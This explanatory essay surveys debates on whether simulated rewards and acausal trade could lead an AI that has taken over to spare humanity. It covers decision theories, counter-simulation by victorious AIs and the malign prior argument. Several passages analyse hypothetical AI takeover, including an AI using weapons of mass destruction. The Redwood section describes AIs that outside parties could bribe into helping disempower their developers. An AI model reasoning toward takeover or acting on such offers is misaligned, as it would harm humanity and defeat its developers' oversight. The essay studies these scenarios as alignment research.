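Soares's main objection was that w might be extremely small. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of aligning AI need not think that humanity will succeed in 20% of the branches that start from today. Present conditions may already determine the same outcome in nearly every branch, and she may not know which outcome it is.

If conditions have settled the outcome against humanity, success would require a run of lucky quantum accidents. Each accident with even odds halves the weight w of the successful branches (their share of the total probability). Soares supposed that success would take 75 of them, which makes the weight 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 1 in 4 × 10²². He calculated that the survivors would struggle to secure a single star for the losers even if they gave up everything they had. Running more simulations would not help, because the survivors would still have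 to give up more than c × (1 − w) / w in total. To save one planet, they would have to give up about 4 × 10²² planets.

Matolcsi did not believe the odds were so low. He also questioned why the branches had to split off today. He suggested starting the count 200 years ago, or including any civilisation similar enough that his own proposal is evidence of what its members would do. He argued that most successful civilisations will have been unsure beforehand that they would succeed, and so will have had the same reason to think of such a plan.

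Matolcsi and Greenblatt argued that Soares's figure of 2⁻⁷⁵ was hard to reconcile with his choice to work on preventing AI takeover. Greenblatt supposed that the risk of takeover would have been higher by 1 in 10 billion if Soares had never existed. Whether Soares was born depended on small accidents some decades ago, and a little quantum randomness could have produced someone else as useful. So over that period, a few lucky accidents can change the risk by at least 1 in 10 billion, vastly more than 2⁻⁷⁵. On the same assumptions, if chance spared Soares an illness, even the extra week of work would lower the risk by about 1 in 10 trillion. Matolcsi said that if no such accident can make a difference, Soares would do better to buy bed nets against malaria.

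Soares answered that a person can reasonably work on a problem whose outcome is already settled if she doesn't know what that outcome is. But he accepted that the figure depends on the starting point. He thought 75 accidents would very likely be enough if the branches split off 50 years ago, because chance would have produced a different population, but very unlikely to be enough if they split off only once the AI's factories were already advancing.

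Soares also pointed out two problems with an earlier starting point. People in branches that split off long ago are less likely to regard today's humans as their own, and they have many more lost populations to rescue. The formula for p accounts for the second problem because it compares all the simulated takeovers with all the real ones. The first problem affects whether these people would want to spend resources on rescuing today's humans at all.

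The simulators could also try to influence the AI's estimate of w. Matolcsi suggests simulating some civilisations less competent than ours. An AI that found itself among badly organised humans would then have to consider that better organised ones might be simulating it. The simulators could even interfere with a simulated AI's reasoning to make it underestimate humanity's chances, so that no AI could trust its conclusion that humans had been bound to fail. Matolcsi is unsure whether this would be ethical.

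### The cost of delay

The AI may lose more than one planet by sparing humanity. The fastest way to start expanding might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, which would leave it uninhabitable. Protecting the humans would then delay the expansion. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach, about one five-billionth of the reachable universe. If other civilisations are expanding towards us, a delay also lets them claim more territory first. Matolcsi argues that the nearest are probably at least 100 million light years away, and estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one hundred-millionth of the reachable resources in total.

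He thinks enough people want to protect their families and friends that successful humans would set aside one ten-millionth of their resources for such payments. Suppose the AI is risk-neutral and the simulators' universe is as large as its own. If sparing humanity costs the AI a fraction L of the universe, and each successful civilisation pays out a fraction B in total, the trade works when w is above L / (L + B).

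| What the AI gives up | Fraction of universe (L) | Lowest w if winners pay one ten-millionth | Lowest w if winners pay everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star, on Soares's figure | 2.6 × 10⁻²³ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻²³ |
| A year's delay, no alien rivals | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1/501 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A year's delay, with alien rivals | 10⁻⁸ | 1/11 | 10⁻⁸ |

The success rate the trade needs depends heavily on whether sparing humanity would really delay the AI by a year. If the AI gives up only a star or less, the trade works even if success is extraordinarily rare. With a year's delay, w has to be above 0.2%, or even 9%, unless the winners are more generous than Matolcsi expects. A success rate of 1 in 10 billion would then be too low even if the winners gave the AI everything.

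Matolcsi doubts that it would. A careful AI would want to make sure it could control its probes before launching them, which would require solving its own version of the alignment problem. That might take a long time anyway, and the AI could meanwhile build its factories on Mars. Some AIs might also not care about a few galaxies at the edge of their reach. For those that do, he suggests placing some simulated Earths in much smaller universes. An AI in our universe would then suspect that the real universe was far larger than ours, and that even a tiny share of it would outweigh what the AI lost by waiting.

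The offer gives humans less protection during the takeover itself. An AI that kills many people forfeits some of its 10 planets, but if the violence makes it more likely to win control of a universe, the penalty is too small to deter it. Matolcsi expects such an AI to spare countries that are not in its way, and to use weapons of mass destruction where they would help it win.

### Making the simulation convincing

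In his earlier essay, Soares argued that an AI would know when it had reached the real world. Reality contains far more computing power than any simulation the AI's makers could run, and the AI could find a coherent account there of where it came from. Faking a global stock market's reaction to a superintelligence's trades would also be hard without simulating the people trading in it.

Matolcsi accepts that present-day humans could not deceive a superintelligence. In his proposal, an intergalactic civilisation with its own superintelligences runs the simulations, and it has to deceive an AI that has only just become able to take over a planet. The civilisation can control everything the AI perceives, and the AI doesn't know what physics or computers are like outside the simulation. If simulation still proved too difficult, the civilisation could set aside real planets, surround them with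 artificial stars, let life evolve there and wait for it to build an AI.

Soares also objected that the survivors would have to guess which AIs to simulate, since an unaligned AI might want paperclips, giant gold obelisks or almost anything else. Matolcsi replied that the survivors don't need to copy any particular AI. He imagined a universe with only two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants corkscrews, in quite different worlds. God tells both that one of them is simulated and will receive 10 real planets if it gives up one simulated planet. If neither can tell whether it is the simulated one, Matolcsi expects both to give up a planet.

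Soares thought the example was unfair because God announced that there were only two AIs. A real AI would have to ask how likely physics was to produce a world like the one it saw. He compared this to a gas that was once compressed into a corner of a chamber and has since spread out. Anyone can make up a plausible arrangement of the molecules, but reversing their motion will almost never lead back to the corner. Similarly, he argued, physics would almost never produce the worlds that simulators invent. There would be vastly more of these invented worlds than of worlds that physics produces, and the simulators could run only a tiny fraction of them. An AI in a world that looked like a product of physics should then be almost certain that it was real. Matolcsi objected that the AI would find it just as hard as the simulators to tell which worlds physics produces.

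He offered to bet $100 on the question and let judges decide. While the two were settling the terms, he persuaded Soares that the simulators didn't have to invent a world. They could look for planets in their own territory where life had evolved, wait until one was about to produce an unaligned AI, and test that AI. Its world would then be real. Soares agreed that an unaligned AI should accept the trade in that case, provided the simulators hid well enough, though he still thought it would be hard to pass off an invented world as a real one. An AI on such a planet is not simulated, but it has the same causal reason to comply as a simulated one, since it can't tell whether someone who will reward it is watching.

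The simulators' principles could also let some AIs infer that they are not in such a simulation. Matolcsi thinks simulators should create only beings who will end up glad to exist. An AI that was constantly miserable and could never be glad to exist could therefore infer that no such simulator had made it, and that it had nothing to gain by sparing anyone. Matolcsi would rather accept this gap in the proposal than create miserable AIs. The simulators might also be unable to reward an AI that wanted something they considered an atrocity, or one whose goals concerned only the particular humans in its own world. Some AIs might not take the idea of being simulated seriously, although Matolcsi guesses that such an AI would be unlikely to manage a takeover.

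## Why a simulator would pay, and whether both sides can reason causally

Matolcsi's proposal assumes that the humans who kept control will pay for something in branches they can't reach. A toy example with two agents, T and S, shows why this is hard to explain under CDT. T is in a world rich in space, which is worth 1 unit to T and 10 to S. S is in a world rich in time, which is worth 1 unit to S and 10 to T. S spends 1 unit on computing to run a copy of T, and the copy hands over its world in the hope of getting hers. If S then pays, she loses 1 unit and has no effect on what the base copy of T does with its own world, so under CDT she doesn't pay.

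S can foresee this before she starts. Running the copy also has no effect on the base copy, so she doesn't run it. If T knows that S reasons causally, it can work this out, so it expects no reward and keeps its world, although S would gladly have spent 2 units to gain 10.

T doesn't have to be sure of payment, only to think it likely enough. Let s be the probability that a simulator who runs T actually pays. Ignoring whatever a copy gives up inside the simulation, the expected gain from complying becomes

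p × s × r − (1 − p) × c

With r = 10, c = 1 and p = 0.5, T complies if s is above 0.1. But if T is confident that all simulators follow CDT and want only resources, s is close to zero. Newcomb's problem avoids this difficulty by stipulating that the predictor fills the box.

The sceptic in the discussion of *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* wrote that whoever is simulating us may not follow a decision theory that recommends acausal trade, may want nothing we have, or may face transaction costs that are too high.

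### Simulators who follow EDT or UDT

A simulator who reasons evidentially can see a benefit in the trade. Suppose T predicts simulators well and complies only if S is the kind who pays. Arranging to pay is then evidence that the base copy complies. That compliance is worth 10 units to S, and paying costs her 2.

However, she loses this reason to pay once she has watched the copy. If the copy is exact, she already knows from its choice what the base copy does, and paying it gives her no further evidence. She would then keep her unit, as a follower of EDT keeps her money in counterfactual mugging after seeing tails. Before she sees any results, she can solve this problem by building a machine that automatically pays compliant copies. She might also pay if there were many other agents whose choices she had not observed and who were likely to comply only if simulators like her paid.

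A follower of UDT pays even after watching, as she does in counterfactual mugging.

| The simulator's theory | Value of setting up automatic payment | What she does after watching the copy comply |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | −2 | Keeps her unit |
| EDT | +8 | Keeps her unit, unless payment is automatic |
| UDT | +8 | Pays |

A causal agent can therefore trade with a simulator who is not a causal reasoner, whether or not the exchange counts as acausal trade. But this doesn't support Davidson's suggestion that it is enough for some powerful agents to follow any one of the three theories. If everyone followed CDT, many agents could be willing to comply without any simulator being willing to reward them.

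Even a follower of UDT gains from paying only if the agent's choice depends on hers. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a forum post from April 2025, considers an AI that follows CDT and distant followers of UDT who would like to bribe it. The post argues that these followers have no motive to pay until the AI can check whether they pay, which it could do by simulating them. The AI has no motive to simulate them, because CDT agents do not start such trades. This argument is too strong if the AI can estimate what such simulators do without simulating them. But an estimate about simulators in general hardly depends on what any one of them does, so each would be tempted to leave the paying to others.

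### Simulators who value keeping their word

A causal reasoner can want things other than resources. If S values keeping a promise at more than 1 unit, she has a causal reason to pay, because paying causes the promise to be kept. This doesn't explain why she would make the promise, though. T's base copy can never hear it, so under CDT she would do better not to take on the obligation.

A simulator who wants to reward good conduct for its own sake also has a reason to run the copies. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* proposes that future humans simulate beings who believe they rule their universe, and watch how those beings treat the weak. The kind ones would receive more of the real world's resources than the harsh ones. The paper's two motives for the tests are that humans value "divine justice" as an end in itself, and that the tests would give a powerful AI some reason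 to suspect that it was being tested too.

Only the desire for justice gives a causal reasoner a motive to run the tests when the time comes, because by then the AI on Earth has already made its choice and the tests can't change it. Talking about the tests today, before people build that AI, might influence it, and the author hopes it will.

One reader objected that the plans of a few humans say little about what is common in the universe, particularly if those humans only want to fool a superintelligence. He added that a civilisation with no alignment problem left to solve would have no reason to run such tests. The author answered that any civilisation in which one side fears losing completely would have a similar motive, and that weak evidence is enough because kindness would take so little of the AI's resources. An AI that gave up a billionth of the 10²² stars within its reach would leave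 about 10 trillion for everyone else. If it expected a universe as large as its own in return, it would comply at any credence above one in a billion. But a simulator who rewards the AI only because she likes justice may not like it enough to hand over a universe.

### Commitments made before the outcome is known

A simulator might also pay because someone had earlier bound her to do so. Whether anyone had a causal reason to bind her depends on what the two sides have in common.

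The humans and the AI in Matolcsi's proposal share a past. Suppose people today think they have an even chance of keeping control of AI. They could build a mechanism that forces them, if they keep control, to give 10 planets to simulated AIs that spare humanity, and leave clear records of it. If they lose control, the AI that takes over can read the records. The commitment therefore has a causal effect on both outcomes. By making it, people give up 0.5 × 10 = 5 planets in expectation for an even chance of saving everyone on Earth, assuming that the records persuade the AI. People who value those lives more than 10 planets have a causal reason to commit, much as they have a reason to buy fire insurance.

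Parties that have never had contact have no such moment. If no signal from S could ever have reached T, a commitment by S has no effect on T, however early she makes it. The aliens in the forum example had provably promised to reward their simulations, but no message from them could reach the agent, who would have to learn of the proof by reasoning. Aliens who had always reasoned causally would have had no motive to make the promise.

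Matolcsi recommends starting with parties that share a past, though for a different reason. In a reply on the Karma Tests post, he suggested that the winners of the AI race should first make deals with the winners in branches that split off after the release of ChatGPT, then with those in branches that split off earlier, and later with worlds that have no connection with ours. He expects each step to be harder, because distant parties have stranger values and fewer obvious points to agree on. He credits much of this view to a conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher.

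### Whether people can bind their future selves

Even with a shared past, the commitment has to bind the people who must carry it out. A commenter called Buck advised Matolcsi not to commit to his plan, and to promise only to think carefully about it once powerful AI had arrived. Buck thought that acausal trade could be dangerous and that strong commitments were unnecessary.

Wei Dai thought no such commitment was possible. He wrote that nothing anyone can do today would bind people who live after that transition, so nobody knows whether they will run the simulations. Another commenter replied that the AI won't know either. If it puts the chance at one half, it should still accept. In the formula above, setting s = 0.5 raises the credence the AI needs from 1/11 to 1/6.

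Matolcsi wanted to commit because he expected his feelings to change. He was afraid that an AI would kill everyone he loved, so giving up a few planets to prevent it seemed clearly worthwhile. A million years after surviving, he might see only the loss of 10 planets. He described the commitment as his present self yelling at his future self, and he expected to keep his word. He conceded that the commitment should have exceptions, for example if the plan turned out to have serious new drawbacks.

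Dai asked why the yelling should have any force. He said that a child who vowed to spend all his future wealth on comic books and action figures would ignore the vow as an adult. Matolcsi agreed that he couldn't make a binding commitment, but thought the comparison supported him, because a rich adult probably would spend one hundred-millionth of his money on action figures if he had solemnly promised to as a child. Dai doubted that this fraction would seem as small to people in the far future. An extra dollar matters little to a rich person today because he has already used his best opportunities to spend money. Future utilitarians who turn resources directly into what they value might find the last planet as useful as the first.

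Elsewhere in the thread, Dai was puzzled that someone who cares only about the one real world would want to overrule her later self, who knows more. Anthony DiGiovanni answered that the later self also has different incentives. He mentioned a well-known case in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that she will pay him afterwards. Before the rescue she wants to be someone who will pay, but once she reaches the cash machine she is better off keeping the money. S is in the traveller's position once she has watched the copy comply.

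Matolcsi's promise therefore relies more on his wish to keep his word than on any binding mechanism. A future civilisation with aligned superintelligences might be able to bind itself properly. But by then it would know it had won and would no longer have a causal reason to buy the insurance. So someone would have to install the mechanism while the outcome was still in doubt.

### Simulators who may themselves be tested

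A simulator also has a causal reason to pay if she might be a simulation. Suppose that her payments cost 10 units. She gives a credence of 0.25 to the possibility that someone is simulating her and will give her 50 units if she pays. Paying then gains her

0.25 × 50 = 12.5

in expectation, which is 2.5 more than it costs. She should pay at any credence above 10/50, or 0.2. This calculation counts the 10 units as a loss even if they are simulated. If she cares only about unsimulated resources, she loses them only if nobody is simulating her, and the threshold falls to 10/60, or one sixth.

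This makes the simulator's decision the same kind as the agent's, and it requires no theory other than CDT. *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) describes a possible hierarchy of simulated and simulating civilisations. If none can be sure that it is unsimulated, each has to consider that its simulators may reward or punish it, perhaps by moral standards. Even the civilisation at the base of the hierarchy may then have a reason to behave well, which gives every other civilisation more reason to do so, in what Bostrom calls a "truly virtuous circle".

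The highest simulator, whom nobody is simulating, will never get her 50 units, but to run a test she must still believe that her chance of being tested is above 0.2. That belief could be reasonable. If there were one tested simulator for every three untested ones, and none could tell which she was, each should put the chance at 0.25. But those tests exist only because untested simulators run them, and untested simulators run them only because they think someone may be testing them. If everyone expected no tests, no one would have a causal reason to run any, so that expectation would also be correct. CDT permits both outcomes, just as it allows Dorothea to reasonably expect either to cooperate or to defect.

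Another difficulty is that each tester has to pay more than the one she tests. The simulator in the example spends 10 units in the hope of getting 50. If whoever gives her the 50 also has a credence of 0.25, she needs to hope for a reward of more than 200, and her own tester needs to hope for more than 800. Ten steps above the 50-unit reward, the reward has to be more than about 52 million. If everyone knew the largest reward that anyone could afford, the tester who was supposed to pay it would have nothing larger to hope for and would refuse. The tester below her would foresee this and refuse too, and so on down to the first simulator.

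The rewards don't have to grow if testers give up little to provide them. With a credence of 0.25, a tester breaks even if she gives up a quarter of what the reward is worth to the recipient. S gives up only a tenth of what her time-rich world is worth to T. The refusals also don't spread downward if nobody knows how large a reward the world outside could provide.

A simulator might have good evidence that nobody is testing her. Bostrom says that simulating a civilisation able to run such simulations would take an enormous amount of computing power, perhaps too much to be feasible. If so, he says, simulated civilisations should expect their simulators to shut them down before they reach that stage. But he also argues that a civilisation that did simulate its ancestors would thereby gain strong evidence that it was itself simulated, and would have to suspect the same of its simulators.

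### Tests that tamper with logic

The Karma Tests post describes a way to stop even a very powerful being from becoming sure that it is at the top. The simulators can't make 2 + 2 equal 5, but they can edit simulated minds so that certain parts of mathematics never occur to them and false parts always seem to work. If a mind notices a contradiction, the simulators rewind it and remove the discovery. In the post's example, a group of old women who have mastered magic rule a simulated world. Whenever they reason from first principles, the simulators make it seem proven that magic should exist. Some of their subjects warn them that this might be a test, but nothing supports the warning.

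An AI that seems to have proved that beings like itself always win would have to consider whether the proof was planted. So would a simulator who seems to have proved that nobody could be simulating her. Because simulators can never quite rule out being in a test themselves, the author thinks they should not punish harsh rulers severely.

Matolcsi thought the AI would struggle to guess what such testers wanted. If they might be tampering with its grasp of logic, it couldn't rely on its idea of an agent, or on simple rules being more likely than complicated ones. The testers might want it to protect octopuses, or never to break a rock. The author replied that the universe has room for kindness to every weaker agent. Matolcsi answered that there wouldn't be enough room if "agent" could mean almost anything and beings who didn't yet exist also counted. He agreed that such trades were worth trying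 eventually, but thought there was a decent chance they wouldn't work at all.

The doubt also affects the calculation meant to motivate payment. A simulator who can't trust her own mathematics has no more reason to trust that 0.25 × 50 is 12.5 than to trust the proof that she is alone. At most, she has a small credence that she is being tested, on terms she doesn't know.

### Mutual simulation and proofs

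An agent that doubts that the simulator pays can't find out by faithfully simulating her, because the simulation would never finish. What she does depends on how the agent behaves in her simulation, so a faithful simulation of her must include her simulation of the agent, which includes the agent's simulation of her, and so on without end.

Andrew Critch, a researcher in AI safety, argues that proofs are a better tool. A proof about someone who is reasoning about you can be short, even when a simulation of the same situation would never finish. He recommends a result called Payor's lemma. Let x mean that both parties cooperate, and let □x mean that there is a proof of x. Each party adopts the rule of cooperating if it can prove □x → x, which means that a proof of mutual cooperation would guarantee mutual cooperation. Cooperation then follows in a few steps:

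1. Because both parties follow the rule, □(□x → x) → x.
2. If x is true, then □x → x is trivially true, so any proof of x can be extended to a proof of □x → x. Hence □x → □(□x → x).
3. Steps 1 and 2 together give □x → x.
4. Step 3 is itself a proof of □x → x, so □(□x → x).
5. Steps 1 and 4 give x, and both parties cooperate.

This avoids the regress but doesn't supply a causal motive. Even if T can prove that S will cooperate, under CDT T should still keep its world. The proof works only for parties that already follow the rule. Without simulated copies, T also loses its usual causal reason to comply.

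One of Critch's readers defended simulations with the related point that belief in them affects what CDT agents do. He also thought that nobody has to nest them, because a simulator can fill in the result of an inner simulation from one she has run separately. Another reader doubted the proofs, because searching for them is impractically slow and it isn't clear how to extend the method beyond toy problems.

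### When simulating someone pays for itself

A causal reasoner often has a good reason to simulate someone she will actually deal with. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, by Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, gives the example of Alice, who has $100,000 in savings and can let an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes $150,000, including all her savings. Without simulation, Bobble will probably tell the AI to defect, so Alice declines.

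Now Bobble shares some of the AI's code, and for $7,000 Alice can simulate the AI and learn what it will do. The game then has an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone, in which Bobble cooperates 93% of the time. Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts Bobble blindly with probability 1/6. If she trusts blindly, she expects

0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250

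and if she simulates, she expects 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000, which is also $16,250. Bobble earns $25,000 by cooperating and 1/6 × $150,000 = $25,000 by defecting. Bobble can't cooperate every time, because Alice would then stop paying for simulations and Bobble would start to cheat. The equilibrium in which Alice walks away also survives.

Kovařík and colleagues find that simulation helps both sides in a broad class of games where lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, simulation helps only the simulator. It can harm both players if cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy.

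In the example, Alice pays for the simulation because it guides what she does to the real AI. S lacks this reason because it can't do anything to the real T. Kovařík and colleagues also assume that the simulator always makes her best reply to what she learns, and acknowledge that this limits their results. After a copy of T has complied, a causal simulator's best reply is to keep the reward, so a promise to pay is no more credible than a threat that would hurt the person who carried it out.

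### Recursive joint simulation

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), by the same three researchers, describes a setting in which both sides can reason causally and still cooperate. Two AI agents in a prisoner's dilemma watch a simulation of themselves playing it before they choose. Only the real agents' choices count.

This changes nothing if the simulated agents have no simulation to watch. Agents who see a simulation then know that they are real and that their choice can't influence the other agent's, so they defect.

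Now suppose the simulated agents also watch a simulation of themselves, and so on, except that each attempt to start another simulation has a 1% chance of failing. Eventually an attempt fails, and the deepest pair has to act without seeing anything. The pair above sees what that pair did, then acts. The results pass upward until the real agents see the whole series and make the real choice. Every agent knows how many simulations are below it but not how many are above, and it has a 1% chance of being real, whatever it has seen.

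Suppose that both agents cooperate unless they have seen someone defect, and take Dorothea's payoffs: 3 each if both cooperate, 2 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector. An agent that has seen only cooperation and is thinking of defecting gains 2 if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents above see the defection and defect in turn, so the real agent gets 2 instead of 3. Its expected gain from defecting is

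0.01 × 2 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.97

so it cooperates. With these payoffs, cooperation is stable whenever the chance of a further simulation is above two thirds.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that the arrangement is equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, with the deepest simulation as the first round. It therefore has a wide range of equilibria. The agents might always defect, or one might force the other to accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations it sees is divisible by ten. The cooperative equilibrium doesn't depend on a view about Newcomb's problem, because each agent cooperates since its choice may affect what others see. The main form of halfing also agrees with thirding here, since an agent never has to choose from the same position twice.

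The real agents are in the position of the highest simulator. Nobody is watching them, and each would gain 2 by defecting, but they cooperate because each is 99% confident of being in a simulation. This cooperation breaks down if the number of simulations has a known limit. With a limit of three, an agent that sees three simulations knows it is real and defects. One that sees two knows that any agent above it will defect anyway, so it defects too, and the same reasoning applies at each level down to the agent that sees none. An uncertain limit can prevent this. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a worker who must pull a lever for each new simulation and will lose patience at some unknown point.

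The arrangement also needs a mechanism that both sides trust. In the paper's practical example, Alice and Bob each want to donate to a charity if the other does. They give programs to Cecile, who runs the nested simulations and donates up to $100,000 for each according to what the top-level programs choose. Parties that can't reach each other have no such mechanism, so each would have to run the simulations alone and hope that the other was doing the same. Under CDT, neither has a reason to start.

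### Rewarding those who reward others

In practice, there might be far too many simulators for each to simulate all the others. A commenter in Davidson's thread objected that civilisations could simulate only a sample, and would have to use statistics to decide how to treat the rest. A civilisation could then benefit from what others did for civilisations like it and do nothing in return. If many did this, trade might break down.

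Suppose each of a million civilisations can spend 1 unit on what the others value, and each gains 10 units if all of them do so. One that stops spending saves 1 unit. Even if every other civilisation's statistics reflected the change perfectly, the average would fall by only a millionth, so the free-rider would lose about 0.00001 units. A causal reasoner doesn't count correlations between her choice and others', but a follower of EDT considers what share of the others is likely to stop if she does. If that share is above a tenth, she expects to lose more than 1 unit, so she keeps spending.

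Davidson replied that if each civilisation simulates a million others, each is simulated a million times on average, however many there are. He thought there was then a stable equilibrium in which simulators reward a civilisation only if they see it rewarding the civilisations it simulates. He left open whether anyone could bring it about.

For a causal reasoner, the proposal works much like the tests of simulators, but with a far higher credence in being tested. Suppose each civilisation divides its 1 unit equally among the million that it simulates, and each payment is worth ten times its cost to the civilisation that receives it. A civilisation that can't tell whether it is simulated should be about 99.9999% confident that it is. If it is simulated, rewarding others earns it 0.00001 units. If it isn't, rewarding others costs it 1 unit. Provided it cares only about unsimulated resources,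 its expected gain is about

0.00001 − 0.000001 = 0.000009

units. This is small but positive, so it pays. If it values simulated resources as much as real ones, paying costs it a full unit either way, and it refuses.

Sampling is less of a problem when each simulated civilisation earns a reward for its own conduct, because any civilisation might be in someone's sample. Civilisations lack this incentive if they can tell they are unsimulated, or if they expect others to judge them by averages. The equilibrium also needs simulations detailed enough to show civilisations running their own simulations, which brings back the regress. A causal reasoner also has no reason to start rewarding others if nobody else does.

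Davidson also suggested that simulators could insert their own universe into the simulations that their simulated civilisations run. Each side would then see how the other treats it specifically, so neither could treat its partner worse than average without being noticed. This change wouldn't give a causal reasoner who knew she was unsimulated any reason to do her part of the trade, since she still couldn't affect her partner's base copy.

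Human societies deal with free-riders by compelling them to contribute. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* recommends taxation for this purpose and warns against futures with millions of independent states that nobody can force to contribute. Civilisations that can't affect one another can never force one another to contribute, and one that is sure nobody is simulating it can keep its unit without fear of a penalty.

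## Rival simulators, threats and exploitation

The compliance condition, p × r > (1 − p) × c, allows for only one simulator. Somebody else could run copies of the same agent and reward them for refusing. A causal reasoner then has to add up what complying would cause in every position it might occupy, and it complies if the total is positive:

Σ pᵢ × rᵢ − p₀ × c

Here pᵢ is the agent's credence that simulator i is running it, and p₀ is its credence that it is the base copy. The term rᵢ is how much more simulator i gives the agent for complying than for refusing, so it is negative if that simulator rewards refusal.

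Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.4 in a simulator who pays 10 for the act, 0.5 in one who pays 8 for refusing, and 0.1 in being the base copy, which loses 1 by complying. Then complying is worth

0.4 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.1

so the agent refuses, even though it is 90% confident that it is simulated. The two offers cancel, and the base copy's small cost decides the matter.

These credences would be correct if both simulators certainly existed and the first ran four copies while the second ran five. The first could win the agent back by paying slightly more than 10.25. It could also run a fifth copy, which would make complying worth 9/11, or about 0.8. Extra copies can therefore influence a halfer more than they did with only one simulator. They still don't make the simulator's existence more probable, but they take credence away from a rival in the same world.

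Rivals matter only if the agent cannot satisfy all of them. An AI could spare the Earth for one simulator and build a monument on Mars for another. Soares worried about offers that compete for the same planet, such as one from an AI in another branch that would turn two planets into paperclips if this AI turned its one planet into staples. He thought most such offers would not come from simulators. A follower of UDT has to consider them all. If he was right, a causal reasoner can ignore most of them, because a distant party that never simulates it adds nothing to its expected-utility calculation.

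### Counter-simulation

The rival simulator might be the same AI at a later stage. In reply to Matolcsi's proposal, Bushnaq argued that an AI that had taken over and wiped out humanity could simulate many societies on the verge of building AI, in just enough detail to fool a young AI. If it expected to win far more often than humans would, it would need few simulations per victory to outnumber the humans' simulations.

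Suppose humans keep control in 1% of civilisations and then run 1,000 simulations each. A young AI that has just taken over should be about 91% confident that humans are simulating it. If every victorious AI also runs 90 simulations, its confidence should fall to about 10%, or about 1% if each runs 1,000.

But a lower credence doesn't by itself change what the young AI should do. With 1,000 simulations on each side, each civilisation has on average 10 human-run copies, 990 AI-run copies and 0.99 real takeovers. If humans give 10 planets for sparing the Earth, complying gains 100 planets across the human-run copies and loses 0.99 in the real takeovers. In the AI-run simulations, complying makes no difference to an AI that wants only real planets, unless the older AI rewards its copies for refusing. The older AI would have to give each copy just over a tenth of a planet, or about 100 planets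 per victory, to avoid giving up one.

Matolcsi replied that running the simulations takes few resources, but outbidding humanity would take many. Some humans would give up far more than one planet to save the Earth, while an AI that values all planets equally would not give up 100 to keep one. His argument holds only if humans offer a lot. If they handed over a total of only 1.2 planets for each real takeover, an older AI could defeat the offer with 0.2.

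An AI that wants only to survive is harder to outbid. Matolcsi suggested that such an AI might conquer the universe, simulate its own early life many times and let every copy live forever, which might take little more than one server per copy. He didn't know how to reason about this strategy. He still expected the AI to spare humans, since doing so would use almost none of its resources and would improve its chances of survival if humans were running the simulation.

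Timing is a bigger obstacle under CDT. By the time an AI has the resources to run counter-simulations, its younger self has already made the choice, so a causal reasoner would gain nothing by rewarding copies. An updateless AI might reward them, but its younger self would not need a large number of copies to reassure it. Bushnaq himself doubted the arms race would be necessary, because he thought a good decision theory would not respond to how many simulations anyone ran. Counter-simulation is therefore most likely to work on a young AI that reasons causally and expects its older self to reason differently.

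### Guessing what the simulators want

An agent that hears nothing from its simulators might think that for every one who rewards an act, another rewards the opposite. If they balance exactly, they drop out of the sum and the agent refuses to avoid the base copy's cost. However, the balance has to be very close. Suppose the agent is 99% confident that it is simulated, the reward is 10 either way and the cost is 1. If it puts 49.6% on simulators who reward the act and 49.4% on those who reward refusal, complying is worth

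0.496 × 10 − 0.494 × 10 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

A difference of 0.2 percentage points is enough, but it is hard to see how anyone could estimate the motives of unknown simulators that precisely. An agent that gives each credence a range, as Weatherson recommends, would probably find that the sum could be positive or negative.

Matolcsi accepts that an AI might think of so many reasons to simulate our world that it gives up on pleasing anyone, or serves whichever simulators seem most likely, friendly or not. He finds it unlikely that many other candidates would be as plausible as a successful humanity. He also expects humanity to be the first simulator the AI thinks of, so humans might get their concession before it makes worse deals with others. That could work on an AI that acts on its first idea, but one that computes the sum will consider the other candidates too.

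Some rivals could say in advance what they want. *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, a February 2026 post from Redwood Research, considers AIs that seek reward and three parties that might influence them from a distance. A hostile country could claim that it will later reward or simulate an AI depending on whether it helped to disempower its developers. A misaligned AI that had taken over could reward those that had assisted it. The developers could promise to have a future superintelligence judge the AI's past actions. The post concludes that such influence is worryingly likely to work. An AI that heard all these promises would know what each party wanted, but it would still have to judge which party would ever be able to keep its promise.

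### The malign prior argument

All these calculations start from the agent's prior, the probabilities it assigns before it has any evidence. If its prior gives too much weight to certain worlds, simulators in those worlds can take advantage of it. A sceptical forum post, *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, traces the worry to a 2016 blog post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose title was *What does the universal prior actually look like?*

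The universal prior comes from Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that no real computer could fully carry out. It considers every program that could have produced the observations so far, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Some short programs generate whole universes. Mark Xu's 2020 account of the argument, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, mentions Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules for switching cells on a grid produce very complex patterns. Intelligent beings might evolve in such a universe, realise that someone elsewhere predicts with the universal prior, and simulate her observations to influence her.

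In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth calls the predictor's world Predictoria and the manipulators' world Adversaria. Adversaria's inhabitants simulate Predictoria up to an important decision, then alter what happens next so that the choices they favour turn out well. If the predictor thinks it is probably in one of these simulations, it will forecast good results from those choices.

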